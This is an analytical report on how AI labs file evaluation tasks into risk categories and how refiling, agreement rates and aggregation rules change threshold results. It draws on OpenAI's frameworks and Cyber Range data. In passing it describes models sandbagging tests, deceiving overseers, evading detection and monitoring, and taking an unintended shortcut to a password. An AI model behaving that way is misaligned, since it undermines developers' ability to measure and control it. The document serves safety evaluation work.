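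Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies would drop risks just as their models approached them. The timing gives her some support, since Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, and the 2023 rules barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored above Medium after safeguards. But the timing doesn't show that OpenAI acted to avoid this limit. The same update allowed the release of High models with adequate safeguards, so persuasion would no longer have blocked a release by itself. Either way, the case shows why a developer should explain a change of category in terms of specific criteria.

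Five months later, Google made the opposite choice. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new critical level for harmful manipulation and said that it built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Asked how Google was limiting the danger, a spokesperson said the company had developed a new set of evaluations, according to *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025). Google also reserves its critical levels for severe harm, so a lower bar for harm probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The companies seem to disagree about whether testing before release can provide useful evidence about manipulation.

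Removing a category also makes it unclear where its borderline tasks belong. In 2023 OpenAI said that tests of deception and social engineering belonged under persuasion. Version 2 includes social engineering in the definition of long-range autonomy, as something a model might need to do during a long attack, and puts deception under another Research Category, "undermining safeguards". A test in which a model tricks an employee into giving up a password therefore used to fall under a category with four risk levels, but now counts toward no threshold unless testers also record it under cybersecurity.

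### Letting one capability affect every category

Some capabilities matter mainly because they make others more dangerous. A developer can treat such a capability as cross-cutting and take it into account when responding to results in several categories.

Google treats machine-learning research this way but still gives it separate levels. Flynn and colleagues add that a model at the higher levels would probably help build other AI systems, and that large-scale use inside Google can itself be risky. One research result can therefore prompt a safety review of both misuse and misalignment.

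OpenAI uses several Research Categories in a similar way. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests (*sandbagging*), OpenAI may use a conservative upper estimate of its capabilities. If a model can undermine safeguards and is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, the case for its safeguards must hold despite that ability.

Long-range autonomy matters to the report on misalignment safeguards, so testers should record evidence of it even though it has no threshold. OpenAI lists five claims a developer could use to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and at least one must cover each plausible route to that harm. One is "lack of autonomous capability", which tests of long-range autonomy can support. If testers record a long, unaided network attack only under cybersecurity, someone could argue from the few autonomy results that the model cannot act on its own, even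 though the best evidence against that claim is elsewhere in the report.

How OpenAI applies this is unclear from the outside. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the responses for Research Categories are only "potential", and that OpenAI doesn't say whether or when it will measure these capabilities. OpenAI's commitment to publish evaluation results mentions only Tracked Categories.

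### The same capability in two OpenAI documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses Californian and EU law, has four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR uses the same four in a sample framework drawn mainly from a draft of the EU Code. This suggests that OpenAI took the categories from regulators rather than rethinking its own criteria. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

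The table shows where several abilities belong in each document. Some entries are inferences from the definitions, since OpenAI doesn't provide such a list.

| Capability | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Model autonomy | AI self-improvement (tracked) | Loss of control |
| Replicating and gathering resources | Model autonomy | Autonomous replication (research) | Loss of control |
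| Deceiving overseers | Persuasion | Undermining safeguards (research) | Loss of control |
| Swaying an election | Persuasion | None | Harmful manipulation |
| Helping to build a nuclear weapon | CBRN | Nuclear and radiological (research) | CBRN |
| Automating large cyberattacks | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity (tracked) | Cyber offence |

The cyberattack category hardly changes in the new document. The upper two of its three tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, as do the biological and chemical tiers.

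The loss-of-control category combines abilities that the Preparedness Framework keeps apart. Its top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control. A model that fully automated AI research but showed no ability to hide what it does would be Critical under AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, but it would fall short of the top loss-of-control tier if that tier requires everything in its description. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, so it may not apply them that strictly.

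The new document also classifies some actions by who initiated them. Cyber offence covers enabling attacks, for example by lowering the barriers for malicious actors, while loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. If a user orders a model to break into a company and steal its data, the result is evidence about cyber offence. If the model does so on its own initiative, loss of control applies as well. The Preparedness Framework's replication category covers both instructed and uninstructed behaviour.

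Manipulation has returned as a category, but it has no tiers, so a test result cannot cross a threshold. OpenAI still believes monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before it. Nuclear weapons are similarly part of the CBRN category, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

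The documents also set different minimum levels of harm. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. A task that tests whether a model could shut down one hospital network might therefore be relevant to the Frontier Governance Framework but too minor for the Preparedness Framework.

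### Who files an individual task?

Neither the current Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework has a rule for assigning an individual task to a category. The criteria and definitions apply to capabilities, and a task that uses two capabilities can meet two definitions. The closest thing to a rule was the 2023 statement that put deception and social engineering tests under persuasion, and replication, adaptation and AI research tests under model autonomy. It assigned each family of tests to a single category and made no provision for a test that combined families. Version 2 removed both categories and did not replace the statement.

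OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, but OpenAI does not explicitly assign anyone to decide which category a borderline task belongs to. In practice, the category may depend on which team built the test. One of OpenAI's reasons for having separate categories in 2023 was that specialists in each field could develop their own evaluations, and a cybersecurity team would naturally report a simulated attack as a cybersecurity result.

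OpenAI may have internal rules that it hasn't published, and other developers may handle the problem differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks.

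## How far do labellers agree on a task's category?

Without a written rule, a task's category depends on the labeller's judgement, and a second expert might choose differently. No AI developer seems to have published figures on how often its staff would agree. Researchers have measured agreement on similar work, such as sorting exam questions by the ability they test, which gives a rough idea of what to expect.

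### Allowing for chance

Two labellers sometimes pick the same category by luck, so a simple percentage overstates how well they share a standard. *Kappa*, which psychiatrists also use to test diagnoses, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two labellers sort 100 tasks into cybersecurity or autonomy. Each puts 60 under cybersecurity and 40 under autonomy, and they agree on 70. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked cybersecurity 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and autonomy 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would have agreed on 52 per cent of tasks by chance. Kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved, is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.375.

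The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when one category is rare. Suppose each labeller puts only 5 of the 100 tasks under autonomy, and they agree on 92. Chance agreement is now 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can look misleadingly low or become unstable when one label dominates, and also reports raw percentages. In this example, though, the low kappa reflects a real problem, because the labellers agreed on only one of the nine tasks that either of them put under autonomy.

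Overall kappa can be high even when labellers agree poorly on borderline tasks. Suppose two labellers agree on all 80 of the easy tasks in a set of 100, but on only half of the 20 borderline ones, which is as often as they would if they chose at random. If both use the two categories equally often, observed agreement is 0.90, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

In these examples, labellers must put each task in one category. When they can choose several, researchers sometimes measure agreement with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of labels that both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one person labels a simulated attack as cybersecurity and another labels it as both cybersecurity and autonomy, the similarity is one half.

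### Mapping benchmark questions to the EU Code

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant large study. It used a language model to label 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) listed in the EU Code of Practice. The aim was to find out how much can be learned about the Code's risks from the benchmarks that developers commonly report.

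After reviewing the public documents of five large developers, the team chose five common benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The largest of the six is MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The team left out tests of pure coding or mathematics. The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills and autonomy, and nine propensities, such as hallucination (stating false information as fact).

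The language model could give a question several labels. It had to apply a label if the question directly tested that attribute, if a correct answer required it, or if the question's main concern related to it. It had to ignore tangential links and general prerequisites such as understanding language. In the instructions' examples of boundary cases, writing Python code to analyse data counted as tool use but not as offensive cyber, and planning a five-year business strategy counted as planning but not as autonomy.

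To check a language model's labels, five researchers with expertise in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions. They first labelled 20 questions together to agree on what the definitions meant. At least two of them then independently labelled about a fifth of the sample, and the team discussed each disagreement until it reached a consensus. Prandi and colleagues compared three language models with the researchers' labels and chose the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which are "substantial" and "almost perfect" on a widely used scale.

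The benchmarks covered hallucination extensively but dangerous capabilities very little. On average, 61.6 per cent of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance, with some questions counting toward both. Only 31 questions in the collection tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of CBRN weapons and 5 tested autonomy. None tested evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

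The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which of its four main risks, so the team matched them itself. The results depend heavily on its choices.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | What the questions mostly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination and social bias; only 642 test manipulation or deception |
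| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use of capabilities and disregard for the law |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Disregard for the law |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment, chiefly through exam questions about ethical theories |

The figure for manipulation is the least convincing. Most of the total comes from history questions, and getting one wrong shows little about whether a model can manipulate anyone. The total also adds up the counts for each label, so a question with two relevant labels may count twice.

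The validation has two weaknesses that matter for borderline tasks. Prandi and colleagues say they measured agreement between the experts but report no figure for it. The published kappas compare the model with answers that the experts had partly settled by discussion, so they don't show how often two experts would independently choose the same labels.

The sample also contained too few examples of the rarest labels. If the model's count of 31 offensive cyber questions is about right, a sample of 597 would contain an average of about 0.1 such questions. The experts probably never saw a cyber question, so a kappa of 0.75 is almost no evidence of how well the model separates cybersecurity from autonomy.

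The zero counts are more believable, since exam questions rarely require a model to copy itself. But the counts cover only six general benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from groups such as METR.

### Agreement in other studies

Few other studies measure agreement on evaluation tasks, but *A2Eval* (2026) does. It sorts tests of embodied AI, meaning systems that perceive and act in physical surroundings, by abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning.

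The other papers label different material. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sorts passages from company documents by the AI risks they acknowledge. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels records of AI agents at work. *SalamahBench* (2026) covers harmful prompts in Arabic, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers the negative effects of AI described in news reports.

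| Study | What the labels describe | Agreement | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A2Eval* | Evaluation items | Average kappa 0.78 between automatic and human-checked labels | The reviewers could see the model's choice |
| Saeri and colleagues | Company statements | Between people, kappa 0.43–0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged a risk; Jaccard similarity 0.48–0.64 on which risks | 24 categories, some of which overlap |
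| Li and colleagues | 50 unsafe agent runs | People matched the final label 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, 67.3% for the type of failure and 84.7% for the harm | Raw percentages; one label allowed for each |
| *SalamahBench* | Prompts | 94.2%, kappa 0.839 | People only confirmed or rejected a proposed category |
| *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* | Effects reported in the news | F1 score 0.90 between GPT-4o and human labels | Only seven broad categories |

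An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of all the correct labels that the model finds.

The highest agreement figures mostly come from easier labelling jobs. Confirming someone else's choice takes less judgement than choosing from a full list, and seeing a suggested answer probably makes people more likely to accept it. The SalamahBench figure also leaves out many of the awkward cases. The two annotators agreed that 390 prompts were harmful, but 99 of these were labelled "Other" and so had no specific category to confirm.

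The result from Li and colleagues is probably a better guide to borderline tasks, because their labellers had to choose the single failure most central to what went wrong, even when several labels fitted. Fine distinctions also caused most of the errors in the benchmark. When reviewers checked all 1,000 records, they changed 5 verdicts about whether a run was safe and 165 of the more detailed labels.

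People may also agree about what a test involves but disagree about how much of an ability is enough to count. In *BenchBrowser* (2026), people and a language model judged whether benchmark items matched a stated topic, skill or use. Most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", and far fewer were between "relevant" and "irrelevant". Two experts might similarly agree that a simulated attack requires some autonomy, but only one might think it requires enough to classify it as an autonomy task.

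### Well-known categories without a measure of agreement

The seven domains used for the news reports and the 24 risks used for company statements both come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), a single reviewer labelled each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant, so there was no second set of labels to compare. When a risk fitted several domains, the reviewer chose the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could belong under either misinformation or malicious use.

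Saeri and colleagues describe the repository's 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to the repository's paper, many risks span more than one. This overlap may account for some of the disagreement they found, though the wording of company statements could matter just as much.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, sorts prompts into 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes human checks on whether a model's response breaks the benchmark's rules. Those checks don't measure whether people would agree on a prompt's hazard category.

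*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a newer version of the standard that separates scoring a response from deciding whether it is a violation, two decisions that labellers could easily confuse. Annotators score how far a response legitimises a hazard and how far it enables one, and a separate document sets which scores count as violations. Separating the decisions would be a sensible precaution for capability tests too, since someone who knows that a label could delay a release may hesitate to apply it.

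Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) address categorisation more directly in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They assigned 19 benchmarks to the EU Code's four risks by first linking each benchmark to specific harms. They report a kappa of 0.82 between two people who graded models' answers, but none for the assignments themselves, and write that "reasonable experts may disagree" about which benchmarks provide the strongest evidence.

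A smaller test in the same paper suggests that manipulation may be especially hard to classify. A reviewer compared original test items with rewritten versions and judged that both tested the same harm in 92 per cent of cyber pairs but only 67 per cent of manipulation pairs. With one reviewer and only 24 pairs for each risk, this is weak evidence, but small changes in wording or setting do seem more likely to change what a manipulation test measures.

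OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that even with a shared taxonomy, "experts may disagree on labels in edge cases", and that training and calibration reduce this ambiguity without removing it. These labels apply to content that OpenAI's monitoring system must classify as harmful or as high- or low-risk dual use. Disagreement over evaluation tasks could well be greater, because OpenAI gives its content labellers a detailed taxonomy but has published none for categorising tasks.

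### Agreement on the wrong category

Labels are reliable when labellers agree on them, but they can still be *invalid*, meaning that they don't match what the task measures. For example, if a company told its staff to file any task that uses hacking tools under cybersecurity alone, they might agree perfectly (a kappa of 1), but the evidence on autonomy would leave out every long network attack that a model carried out unaided.

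In Bench-2-CoP, the experts and the model seem likely to have often made the same labelling mistake. The model labelled 9,502 questions as tests of processing "multiple modalities", such as images and sound, and these made up 81 per cent of all its capability labels. Prandi and colleagues call the number "highly misleading" because most of the questions only describe visual material in words. Yet the model's capability labels agreed well with the experts' in the sample that both labelled, and most of the capability labels in that sample were probably "multiple modalities".

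Validity is harder to check than reliability because testers can't observe a capability directly. *ECBD* (2024), a guide to benchmark design, advises designers to define each capability and explain what evidence would show it. For autonomy, testers could compare a model's results with and without software that does the planning for it. If the scores barely change, the task probably doesn't test planning much, even if many experts agree that it does.

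A label based on a task's description can also fail to match what the model does in a run. One of OpenAI's simulated attacks required GPT-5.3-Codex to find and exploit a flaw in a server's encryption, and any expert reading the description would have called it a test of cryptographic skill. The model instead recovered the password from a logging service that the testers had accidentally left exposed, so that run did not demonstrate cryptographic skill. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model found the intended flaw.

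In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model judged the safety of 1,050 interactions, and all three agreed on 90 per cent of them. Labels based on the prompt alone matched their judgements only 57 to 63 per cent of the time, mainly because models often responded safely to malicious prompts. The prompt labels were therefore poor evidence of whether an interaction was safe, even if they described the prompts accurately.

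Language models can make labels more consistent. In the study of company statements, the model's labels matched people's labels more closely than people's labels matched each other, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88 on whether a passage acknowledged a risk. Researchers can also repeat the labelling cheaply. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a language model classified each AI incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that appeared at least twice.

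Repeating the labelling removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time. If the instructions omit autonomy from the definition of a long cyberattack, the model will probably omit it in all three runs. Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and both may follow the same flawed definition. Checking the labels against experts' answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that copies the experts' errors gets a higher kappa than one that corrects them.

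Language models also sometimes disagree with each other. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* had two models rate test items on several scales, and dropped two of the scales because the models agreed so poorly on them. One of the dropped scales was prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. A model would probably need this ability to carry out a long attack without help.

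## How much can refiling one task change a threshold result?

Experts can disagree about where a task belongs without changing any decision, for example when the model is far from the threshold or the task is one of hundreds. The effect of moving a task depends on its score, the number of other tasks in the category and the aggregation rule.

### The effect on an average

Suppose a category contains n tasks with a mean score of m, and testers move out one task with a score of x. The other n − 1 scores add up to nm − x, so the category's mean changes by:

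(m − x) / (n − 1)

If the testers add the task to another category, that category's mean changes too. With n and m now standing for the new category's size and mean before the move, the change is:

(x − m) / (n + 1)

Refiling a task has little effect on a category's mean score if the task scored close to the mean or the category is large. For example, moving a failed task, with a score of 0, out of a category with a mean of 60 per cent raises the mean by 6.7 percentage points if the category started with 10 tasks, but by only 0.6 points if it started with 100.

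When the mean is high, moving out a failed task changes it more than moving out a successful one. With 15 tasks and a mean of 80 per cent, moving out a failure raises the mean by 5.7 points, while moving out a success lowers it by 1.4. Someone could lower a high score more by adding hard tasks than by moving out successes, since one extra failure would lower the mean by 5 points.

### OpenAI's Cyber Range

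In February 2026 OpenAI published a pass or fail result for each scenario in its Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks, so outsiders can recalculate the scores if they classify a scenario differently. A model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 (80 per cent), and its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (53 per cent).

Testers could argue for filing several of these scenarios elsewhere:

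- EDR Evasion: the model must learn a network's detection rules and avoid setting off alarms. If it triggers too many, the system temporarily locks it out.
- Firewall Evasion: the model uses a known flaw to obtain privileged credentials, then changes the network's access policy.
- CA/DNS Hijacking: the model forges a trusted certificate and redirects network traffic to steal a key.
- Medium Command and Control: the model must take over a machine through an unreliable connection.

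The case for moving EDR Evasion is the strongest of the four, because a misaligned model would need the same skill to get past its developer's monitoring. CA/DNS Hijacking looks more like ordinary hacking, although OpenAI says it added scenarios to test different capabilities, including defence evasion and complex attacks on network infrastructure. Medium Command and Control partly tests autonomy, since OpenAI treats success on it as a sign of better long-horizon control and recovery.

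The table shows the pass rates after moving different scenarios out of the cyber category.

| Scenarios moved out | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12/15 (80%) | 8/15 (53%) | 27 |
| EDR Evasion | 12/14 (86%) | 8/14 (57%) | 29 |
| Medium Command and Control | 11/14 (79%) | 8/14 (57%) | 21 |
| Both evasion scenarios | 11/13 (85%) | 8/13 (62%) | 23 |
| Both evasion scenarios and CA/DNS Hijacking | 11/12 (92%) | 8/12 (67%) | 25 |

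Moving the Medium Command and Control task slightly lowers GPT-5.3-Codex's score, because that model passed it, and raises GPT-5.2-Codex's, because that model failed it. The same change can therefore make one model look less dangerous and another more dangerous.

OpenAI publishes no numerical cutoff for the Cyber Range, so any cutoff here is hypothetical. With a cutoff of 60 per cent, refiling the two evasion scenarios and CA/DNS Hijacking would make GPT-5.2-Codex pass. With a cutoff of 75 per cent, none of the refilings in the table would change either model's result. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex passed, which implies that any fixed cutoff was no higher than 80 per cent.

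Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people know when a model is approaching one. A published number would also let outsiders check whether refiling a disputed task could have changed the result. Most of the company cyber thresholds they collected use words rather than numbers, though one from the AI company Magic includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure.

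The treatment of missing results can change a score more than refiling a task. OpenAI's table has no results for GPT-5.2-thinking, another earlier model, on the four newest scenarios, but its published score of 47 per cent is 7 out of 15, which includes those four in the total. On the 11 scenarios with results, it passed 7, or 64 per cent. That 17-point difference is larger than any change in the table above.

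Adding those four scenarios also widened the measured gap between the models from 9 points to 20. On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 91 per cent and the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 82 per cent. On all 15, they scored 80 and 60 per cent. The new scenarios made the test harder and probably more informative, but a threshold chosen for the old set would no longer mean the same thing.

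A clerical error can have a similar effect. OpenAI writes in its text that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario called Leaked Token, but its table lists GPT-5.2-Codex as the model that solved it. The published pass rates match the table. If the text were right, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have scored 67 per cent instead of 60, and GPT-5.2-Codex would have scored 47 instead of 53.

### Averages, conjunctive rules and disjunctive rules

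The Cyber Range is only one part of OpenAI's cyber assessment. Its High threshold is disjunctive. As Jackson and colleagues set it out, a model can remove bottlenecks to attacks by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets "OR" by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. But when OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm by either route, it found that each one had required the same three skills. It therefore uses three evaluations, each tied to one skill:

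| Skill | Evaluation | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Success within 12 attempts, estimated from 16 |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range | At least one success in 16 attempts |
| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications | Average success on a single attempt, over three runs |

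A model meets the High threshold if it satisfies any one of the criteria, but OpenAI will not consider it High unless it does well on all three evaluations, and even that is "necessary but not sufficient". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definite proof that it was High, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out.

The aggregation rule determines which refilings matter. Suppose a category has three evaluations of 10 tasks each, with a cut of 65 per cent. Model A passes 9, 8 and 6 tasks, and Model B passes 6, 5 and 4. For each model, testers then move one failed task out of the evaluation where the model scored 6 out of 10, raising that score to 6 out of 9, or 67 per cent.

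| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three scores must reach 65% | Crosses before and after (77%, then 79%) | Stays below (50%, then 52%) |
| Every score must reach 65% | Crosses only after the move | Stays below |
| Any one score must reach 65% | Crosses before and after | Crosses only after the move |

Averaging three evaluations reduces the effect of a change in one score. Under a conjunctive rule, which requires every score to cross its threshold, a small change in one score can flip the result, but only if all the others have already crossed. Under a disjunctive rule, which requires only one score to cross, it can do so only if none of the others has crossed.

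Refiling tasks may not change the result when a threshold requires a model to meet several conditions, as with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI says the model lacked the operational consistency required for High. Moving both evasion scenarios and CA/DNS Hijacking would have raised its Cyber Range score by 13 points, but the overall finding would probably have stayed the same because the model would still have lacked consistency.

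A much smaller change to CVE-Bench might have affected the result. On a set of 34 CVE-Bench challenges, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent. If the older model fell short on this benchmark, which OpenAI implies but does not state, the pass mark was between those scores. Removing one challenge that GPT-5.2-Codex always failed would have raised its score by 0.87/33, or 2.6 percentage points, to almost 90 per cent. That might have been enough to pass, although OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considered other evidence.

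CVE-Bench is a borderline evaluation because its challenges require a model to find and exploit flaws, the same skill OpenAI measures with capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency because its experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, so repeated failures suggest unreliability rather than a lack of skill. This is reasonable, but a model that was very consistent at something other than web hacking could still score badly.

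Moving a task between evaluations can also change its score, because each evaluation has its own scoring rule. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts at a task would average 10 per cent under CVE-Bench's rule. But it would have an 81 per cent chance of passing under the Cyber Range's rule, which requires only one success in 16 attempts. The formulas for the mean hold x constant, so they can badly understate the effect of such a move.

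The choice of which evaluations a model must pass can affect the result more than anything else. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI reported this result but did not make CyScenarioBench one of its three required evaluations. If it had, GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed the conjunctive rule at any cutoff above zero.

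### Counting a task twice, or not at all

Testers can count a borderline task under both categories instead of choosing one. This is usually right when each category has its own threshold, since the task is evidence about both. But in an overall average across categories, the task would have twice the weight of any other.

Double counting also matters when a rule combines two categories. Suppose a model is just below the cut in both cybersecurity and autonomy, and one more success in either would take it over. It has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at each remaining task. The chance that the rule is met depends on whether the categories share a task:

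| Rule | A separate task decides each category | One shared task decides both |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories must cross | 4% | 20% |
| Either category must cross | 36% | 20% |

The figures for separate tasks assume the results are independent. That assumption is probably too strong, since a model that does well on one long attack is more likely to do well on another. Still, a shared task makes one lucky run look like two separate pieces of evidence. This matters for the safeguards OpenAI says it requires when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

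Refiling a task can do more harm if the task then counts toward no threshold, even when the score hardly changes. If testers had moved Medium Command and Control from cyber to autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber score would have fallen by only 1 point. But in February 2026 OpenAI had no threshold or robust evaluation for long-range autonomy, and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line. The task's result would have counted toward no threshold, although it was some of the best evidence that the model could recover from setbacks during a long attack.

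A test can also count at one company but not at another. Jackson and colleagues report that Meta's cyber outcomes include large-scale fraud through long, automated scams. OpenAI separates the sustained operations in its cyber threat model from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing. A model that ran a month-long romance scam would be fairly direct evidence for Meta's cyber assessment, but might not count toward any of OpenAI's tracked categories.

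Some tasks go uncounted for practical reasons. OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of infrastructure problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on those. Its score on all 40 would have been between about 77 per cent, if it had failed the other six, and about 92 per cent, if it had passed them. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide compared with the 3 points that separated the model from its predecessor.

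The way testers score refusals can also change a result, since they can count them as failures, leave them out or count them as successes. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI counts these answers as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Counting them as failures would have lowered the score by 30 percentage points, far more than refiling one task plausibly could.

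### Raising two averages at once

Moving a task from one category to another can raise the average score of both. Statisticians call this the *Will Rogers phenomenon*, after a joke attributed to the American comedian that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

Alvan Feinstein, Daniel Sosin and Carolyn Wells named the effect in a 1985 paper on lung cancer. They compared patients treated in 1977 with patients treated between 1953 and 1964, and found that the later group had better survival at every stage. This was partly because newer scans revealed small tumours elsewhere in the body, so doctors placed some patients in a more advanced stage than they would have before. These patients were sicker than most early-stage patients but healthier than most advanced-stage patients. Reclassifying them therefore raised the survival rates in both stages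 without helping anyone live longer.

The same thing can happen with evaluation tasks. Suppose a model has the following scores, and testers move the task with a score of 0.4 from cybersecurity to autonomy.

| | Cybersecurity scores | Mean | Autonomy scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.25 |

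The model has not changed, and the mean of all six scores is still 0.45. But the cybersecurity score would now cross a threshold of 0.80, and the autonomy score has also risen. Moving the task back would lower both means, so a developer could also use refiling to make a model look safer in both categories.

Moving a task from a higher-scoring category to a lower-scoring one raises both categories' means if the task's score lies between them. A single pass-or-fail task can't do this, because its score is always 0 or 1, but a group of such tasks can. In the Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex passed one of the three scenarios in the bottom row of the earlier table. Suppose testers moved those three into an autonomy category where it had passed 2 of 10 tasks. Its cyber score would rise from 80 to 92 per cent, and its autonomy score from 20 to 23 per cent.

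This is a particular problem when a developer changes its filing between two models. Even if both models solved exactly the same tasks, a report that used each model's original filing could show progress in both categories. Rescoring the older model under the new filing would remove this apparent progress.

### Is the effect larger than chance?

A score from 15 scenarios is imprecise however testers file them. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks OpenAI might have simulated, the standard error for 12 passes out of 15 would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about 10 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 55 to 93 per cent. Moving EDR Evasion changes the score by 6 points, and moving all three scenarios in the bottom row changes it by 12.

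By this standard, moving one task rarely matters much. A developer that would decide differently because of a 6-point change is probably relying too heavily on a 15-scenario test.

But chance error shrinks as testers add tasks, while the effect of a filing rule may not. If a rule moves out a fraction f of all tasks, and those tasks have a mean score of y, the category's mean changes by:

f(m − y) / (1 − f)

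This formula does not include the number of tasks. In the Cyber Range example, f is one fifth, m is 0.8 and y is one third, so the change is 11.7 points. The next table shows the results for a larger test with the same proportions.

| Number of scenarios | Standard error | Effect of the filing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.3 points | 11.7 points |
| 150 | 3.3 points | 11.7 points |
| 1,500 | 1.0 point | 11.7 points |

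With 15 scenarios, the filing rule affects the score about as much as chance does. With 1,500, it would be by far the larger source of error, and the narrow error bars would make the score look more trustworthy than it was.

A filing rule also tends to push every model's score in the same direction. As long as models are worse at evasion than at other hacking, moving evasion tasks to another category will raise their cyber scores. This still seems to have been true of GPT-5.3-Codex, which in Irregular's tests succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 per cent at evasion. The average of the three is 70 per cent, or 79 per cent without evasion. Irregular avoids this problem by reporting the three figures separately.

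The effect can be even larger if someone chooses the filing after seeing the results. By choosing which three scenarios to move, a tester could give GPT-5.3-Codex any of four scores from 75 to 100 per cent, and GPT-5.2-Codex any of four from 42 to 67 per cent. Few of these choices would be defensible, but even five scenarios that could each reasonably be included or excluded allow 32 different filings. Ordinary error bars don't account for this choice, which is one reason to recalculate a decision under every defensible filing.

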